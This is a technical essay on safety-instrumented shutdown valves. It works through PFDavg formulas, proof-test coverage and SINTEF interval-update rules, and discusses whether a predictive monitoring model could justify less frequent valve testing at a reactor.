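Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ. The chance that the valve has failed by t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that product is small. The chance rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, where T is the test interval. The average probability of failure on demand, PFDavg, is therefore about half the final value:

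PFDavg = λT/2

In *Proof Testing*, Green and Bell (2017) explain the formula by noting that a fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval.

The formula applies to a single channel, meaning one valve with no backup. It assumes that λ is constant, λT is below about 0.1, the test reveals every dangerous fault, and technicians immediately restore the valve to new condition. It also ignores the time the valve is out of service for testing or repair.

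Let λ be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one hidden dangerous failure in about 57 years. That is towards the upper end of the failure databases that Kriescher compared, which range from about 0.2 to 2.5 failures per million hours for a shutdown valve assembly. With yearly tests:

PFDavg = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088

This is within the SIL 2 range, which runs from 0.001 up to 0.01. With a test every three years, the result is 0.026, which is SIL 1. The valve reaches the SIL 2 limit 10,000 hours after a test, so a yearly test can be less than two months late. Liu and Rausand, in *Proof testing of safety-instrumented systems*, simulated a system with the same failure rate and yearly tests and got almost the same answer, 0.0087.

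These figures cover only the valve. The sensor and logic add to the chance of failure, so the 0.005 used so far for the whole trip implies a better valve or more frequent tests. The failure rate is also uncertain. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) warns that rates for similar components can differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction. If this valve's true rate were three times the assumed one, yearly tests would give 0.026, the same as testing every three years at the assumed rate.

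### How much credit a model could earn

Now suppose a model monitors the actuator's air pressure and the solenoid's current. It reveals a share c of the hidden failures soon after they occur, and the plant repairs them promptly. Only the rest have to wait for a proof test:

PFDavg = (1 − c) × λT/2

The table compares adding the model to yearly tests with using it to replace two of every three.

| True share revealed by the model | PFDavg, yearly tests kept | PFDavg, tests every three years |
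|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0088 | 0.026 |
| 40% | 0.0053 | 0.016 |
| 62% | 0.0033 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 0.0018 | 0.0053 |

With three-yearly tests, the model has to reveal more than about 62% of hidden failures to bring the valve back into the SIL 2 range. If the plant claims 80%, it calculates a probability of failure on demand of 0.0053. If the model actually reveals only 40%, the probability is 0.016, three times as high. With one loss of cooling every ten years, valve failures would then lead to a runaway about once in 630 years instead of once in 1,900, and nothing in daily operation would reveal the difference. If the plant keeps its yearly tests, the probability is 0.0088 even if the model reveals no hidden failures.

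Prompt repair matters as much as detection. Suppose the model detects 80% of failures, but a spare part takes three months to arrive while the reactor keeps running. The valves awaiting repair add 0.0035 to the average (0.8 × 0.000002 × 2,190 hours), which brings it back to 0.0088 and removes all the benefit over yearly tests without a model. *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes* notes that several earlier reliability models assume almost immediate repair. The plant could stop the reactor whenever technicians confirm a valve fault, but it would have to subtract the cost of those stoppages from the expected savings.

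A PFDavg of 0.0053 would not by itself make the valve SIL 2. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* lists two other conditions: hardware fault tolerance, which is the ability to keep working after a device fails, and systematic capability, which concerns preventing mistakes in design, installation and use. A monitoring model does not add a second valve or correct one that is too small for the job.

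### The model becomes part of the safety argument

Once the calculation includes c, the trip's safety rating depends on the model. The model is at usage level A2 because it serves as a diagnostic for the trip, so there is no recognised way to get a deep network accepted if engineers cannot adequately check it. The plant also has to justify everything between the fault and the repair, including the sensors, the data link, the planner who reads the notice and the supply of spare parts. Retraining may change c, so the plant would have to revisit the calculation each time.

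The credit can also undermine the independence of the reactor's protection. If one data historian supplies both the pump model and the valve model and it freezes, the plant may miss a worn pump bearing and a stuck trip valve during the same weeks. Cooling is then more likely to fail while the trip is less likely to work, so multiplying the average probabilities of the two failures would underestimate the risk of both happening together.

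In Automation World's *Aligning Predictive Maintenance with Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hugo Dozois-Caouette, an executive at the maintenance software supplier MaintainX, recommends that such software supplement safety systems, not replace them, and that safety systems never rely on its data. This is one executive's opinion, but it goes against the company's interest in selling the software as a substitute for tests.

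### How many failures would prove the claim?

The direct way to estimate c is to count how many hidden failures the model revealed and how many it missed. At a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the reactor's valve would have one hidden failure every 57 years on average, and a company with 100 similar valves would see fewer than two a year.

By the same calculation as for the weld inspections, the model would have to reveal seven out of seven failures to show with 95% confidence that c is above 62%. The fleet of 100 valves would take about four years to produce seven failures. If the model missed one, it would have to reveal ten out of eleven. Showing that c is above 80% would require 14 out of 14, which would take about eight years.

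A plausible but imperfect record is much weaker evidence. If the model revealed eight failures out of ten, the estimated share of failures it reveals would be 80%, but the 95% lower bound is about 49%. With tests every three years, a share of 49% gives a PFDavg of 0.013, which is in the SIL 1 range.

The company also has to continue its yearly tests while it collects this evidence. It normally discovers a failure that the model missed only when someone tests the valve or the reactor needs it. If the company lengthens the test interval before it has the evidence, it will find missed failures later and c will look better than it is. The fleet's valves must also resemble the reactor's valve in design and service, because a model that recognises sticking in clean gas may not do so in a fluid that leaves deposits.

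Engineers could add examples by creating faults on a test bench, such as a partly blocked exhaust or a weaker spring. This would show which kinds of fault the model can recognise, but not how common each kind is in service, which also determines c.

### What tests find in shutdown valves

Proof tests miss some failures too. HSE notes that some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, cannot be tested without destroying them, and that others can only be tested with the process stopped. A valve that closes easily when the plant is idle may stick under full flow and pressure.

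Engineers call the share of dangerous hidden failures that a test reveals its proof test coverage. In Kriescher's review, published estimates for a full closure of a shutdown valve ranged from 35% to 90%. Some of the spread comes from different assumptions about whether the valve has to seal tightly. A basic formula allows for the failures that the test misses:

PFDavg = k × λT/2 + (1 − k) × λM/2

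where k is the coverage and M is the time until the plant replaces or completely overhauls the valve. Suppose the reactor's valve stays in service for ten years with yearly tests. At 90% coverage, PFDavg is 0.017, so the valve is already outside the SIL 2 range. At 35% it is 0.060.

When tests are imperfect, it also matters which failures the model reveals. Suppose the test covers 90% of failures and the model reveals 80%, all of which the test would have found anyway. With three-yearly tests, PFDavg is then 0.011. If the model revealed the same share of every kind of failure, PFDavg would be 0.0065. The same value of c can therefore give either SIL 1 or SIL 2. A model is most useful if it reveals faults that the test misses, such as slow closure under working pressure.

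In a partial-stroke test, technicians or an automatic device typically move the valve 5% to 20% of its travel while the process keeps running. This shows that the valve is not stuck open, but not whether it would close fully, how long that would take or whether it would leak.

Kriescher describes two ways to use the extra information. Suppose a partial test every six months reveals 60% of hidden failures and a full test reveals them all. If the plant keeps its yearly full tests, PFDavg falls from 0.0088 to 0.0061. To save money, it can instead stretch the full tests to about 21 months and keep PFDavg at 0.0088. The second option depends on the 60% figure just as a longer interval depends on c, although a partial test at least moves the valve.

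Kriescher also estimated the coverage of both kinds of test with a fuzzy inference system, which turns experts' graded judgements into numbers. Kriescher concludes that the results could support doubling the typical intervals, from six months to a year for partial tests and from one year to two for full tests. This conclusion needs caution at the reactor, because doubling both intervals doubles PFDavg for the failures the tests can find. In the example, it would rise from 0.0061 to 0.012, which is above the SIL 2 limit. Only a valve with a PFDavg well below that limit to begin with could stay within SIL 2.

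The system's reported R² of 0.96 measures agreement with the conventional calculation of coverage, not how many real failures the tests caught. Kriescher also analysed maintenance records from industry and recommends further validation. The work is useful for organising expert opinion about tests, but it does not show that live monitoring can replace the tests.

Condition-based testing sets a valve's next test date according to its condition. In *Optimization of maintenances following proof tests for the final element*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) question the assumption that valves fail at a constant rate, because corrosion and wear build up. In their example, a valve should close in 12 seconds and counts as failed if it takes more than 15. One that takes between 14 and 15 still works but needs maintenance. They model the gradual wear and use each test result to choose the maintenance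 and update later test intervals.

If the reactor's valve took 12.1, 12.6 and 13.7 seconds to close in three successive yearly tests, the plant would have good reason to test it again within months. A steady 12.1 seconds would better support a longer interval, though it would do little to predict sudden failures such as a broken spring. In either case the data come from closing the valve, so a plant that tested every three years would take six years to collect three readings.

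Unplanned shutdowns can provide more evidence of whether valves work. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) describes information systems that automatically report which valves worked when a plant stopped. Software that analysed each closure would use evidence from real operating conditions.

### Changing the interval from field data

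Plants can already change test intervals without a predictive model. Under a guideline by Hauge and Lundteigen, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, a plant uses the failures it has found to make a new estimate of the failure rate, then compares that estimate with the rate its designers assumed. The plant may consider doubling the test interval if the new estimate is less than half the design rate and its whole 90% confidence interval lies below the design rate. It must halve the test interval if the estimate is more than twice the design rate and the whole confidence interval lies above the design rate.

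A worked example concerns 35 valves that release pressure in an emergency. They are tested yearly and have a design rate of 2.9 dangerous failures per million hours. One valve failed in three years, for an estimated rate of 1.1. That looks low enough to justify doubling the time between tests, but the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 5.2. A more flexible method in the guideline combines the field data with the design rate and gets 1.6, which would support testing about every 22 months. The guideline rounds this down to 18. If no valve had failed, the calculation would give 43 months, but the guideline never allows more than a doubling, so the limit would be 24. It also caps all test intervals at 36 months.

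The reactor's single valve has a design failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so it would need about 131 years without a failure to qualify for a doubling of its test interval under these rules. A group of 44 similar valves could provide the same evidence in three years. Even then, the plant could move only to two-yearly tests, for which the formula gives 0.0175 at the original failure rate. The plant would have to show that the failure rate was actually lower and would stay lower.

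In addition to a calculation, Hauge and Lundteigen therefore require engineers to check that staff recorded every failure and classified it correctly, that the equipment is still the same type, and that the tests can find the relevant faults. Engineers also consider whether a valve might wear out or collect deposits during the longer interval. If several valves fail from the same cause, such as sand, the plant should remove the cause instead of only testing more often.

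Vatn's *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* adds further caution by replacing the average estimate of the failure rate with a value that the true rate has about a 70% chance of being below. It also gives older data less weight at each update, partly because ageing valves may no longer perform as they did when new.

SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) updates the 2008 edition and still includes methods for revising failure rates and test intervals. A plant should use the current rules, but a single reactor will still provide too little failure data.

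A predictive model could distort this method if staff change how they count failures. Suppose the valve model reveals four hidden failures and technicians repair them before the yearly tests, which find one more. If staff record only that one, the failure rate appears to fall by 80% and the rules may permit a longer interval. The plant would be relying on the model to justify less testing without having approved it. Staff should keep counting all five as dangerous undetected failures until the safety case formally includes the model.

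Software can help with failure records. SINTEF's *Potential for automated follow-up of safety equipment* finds that producing good failure data takes considerable manual effort and investigates ways to automate reporting and classification. An engineer can check a suggested classification against the technician's notes, so using software this way is less risky than letting it postpone a test.

### When fewer tests might be safer

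Besides saving money, longer intervals can reduce the harm that tests cause. Zhang and colleagues warn that fully closing a valve can wear its seat and that stopping and restarting a process causes losses. *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration* adds that frequent interruptions may raise the overall risk. Technicians can also forget to reconnect a wire after a test, or to remove a device that limits the valve's travel. HSE recognises that some tests expose workers to pressure or toxic materials, a danger that the runaway calculation leaves out.

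During a partial test, the valve can close fully and shut the plant down if the solenoid fails to reset or an operator holds the test switch for too long. Some mechanical devices that limit the valve's travel also prevent it from responding to a real emergency during the test.

A calculation shows how far the argument about time out of service goes. Suppose each test disables the trip for d hours while the reactor runs. This adds d/T to PFDavg, and the total is lowest when:

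T = √(2d/λ)

If testing the reactor's valve takes four hours, the best test interval is 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. Testing every week would make the trip less dependable, but that doesn't justify extending the interval from one year to three. The case for a longer interval is stronger if a valve has a much lower failure rate or if the test itself is dangerous. If technicians have to open a toxic gas line for each test, the plant should compare that danger with the risk from a hidden failure. With a safer test method, the plant may not need a longer interval.

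The valve model can still change test dates, provided it only brings them forward. Liu and Rausand simulated a safety system in which technicians did an extra full test whenever they repaired a fault the system had detected itself. With such a fault about every 5,000 hours, PFDavg from hidden failures fell from 0.0087 to 0.0046. Postponing the next scheduled test to a full interval after the extra one made almost no difference in the long run. At the reactor, a warning from the model could likewise trigger an early full test, with the next one due a year later. If the model missed a fault, technicians would still test the valve within a year of its last test.
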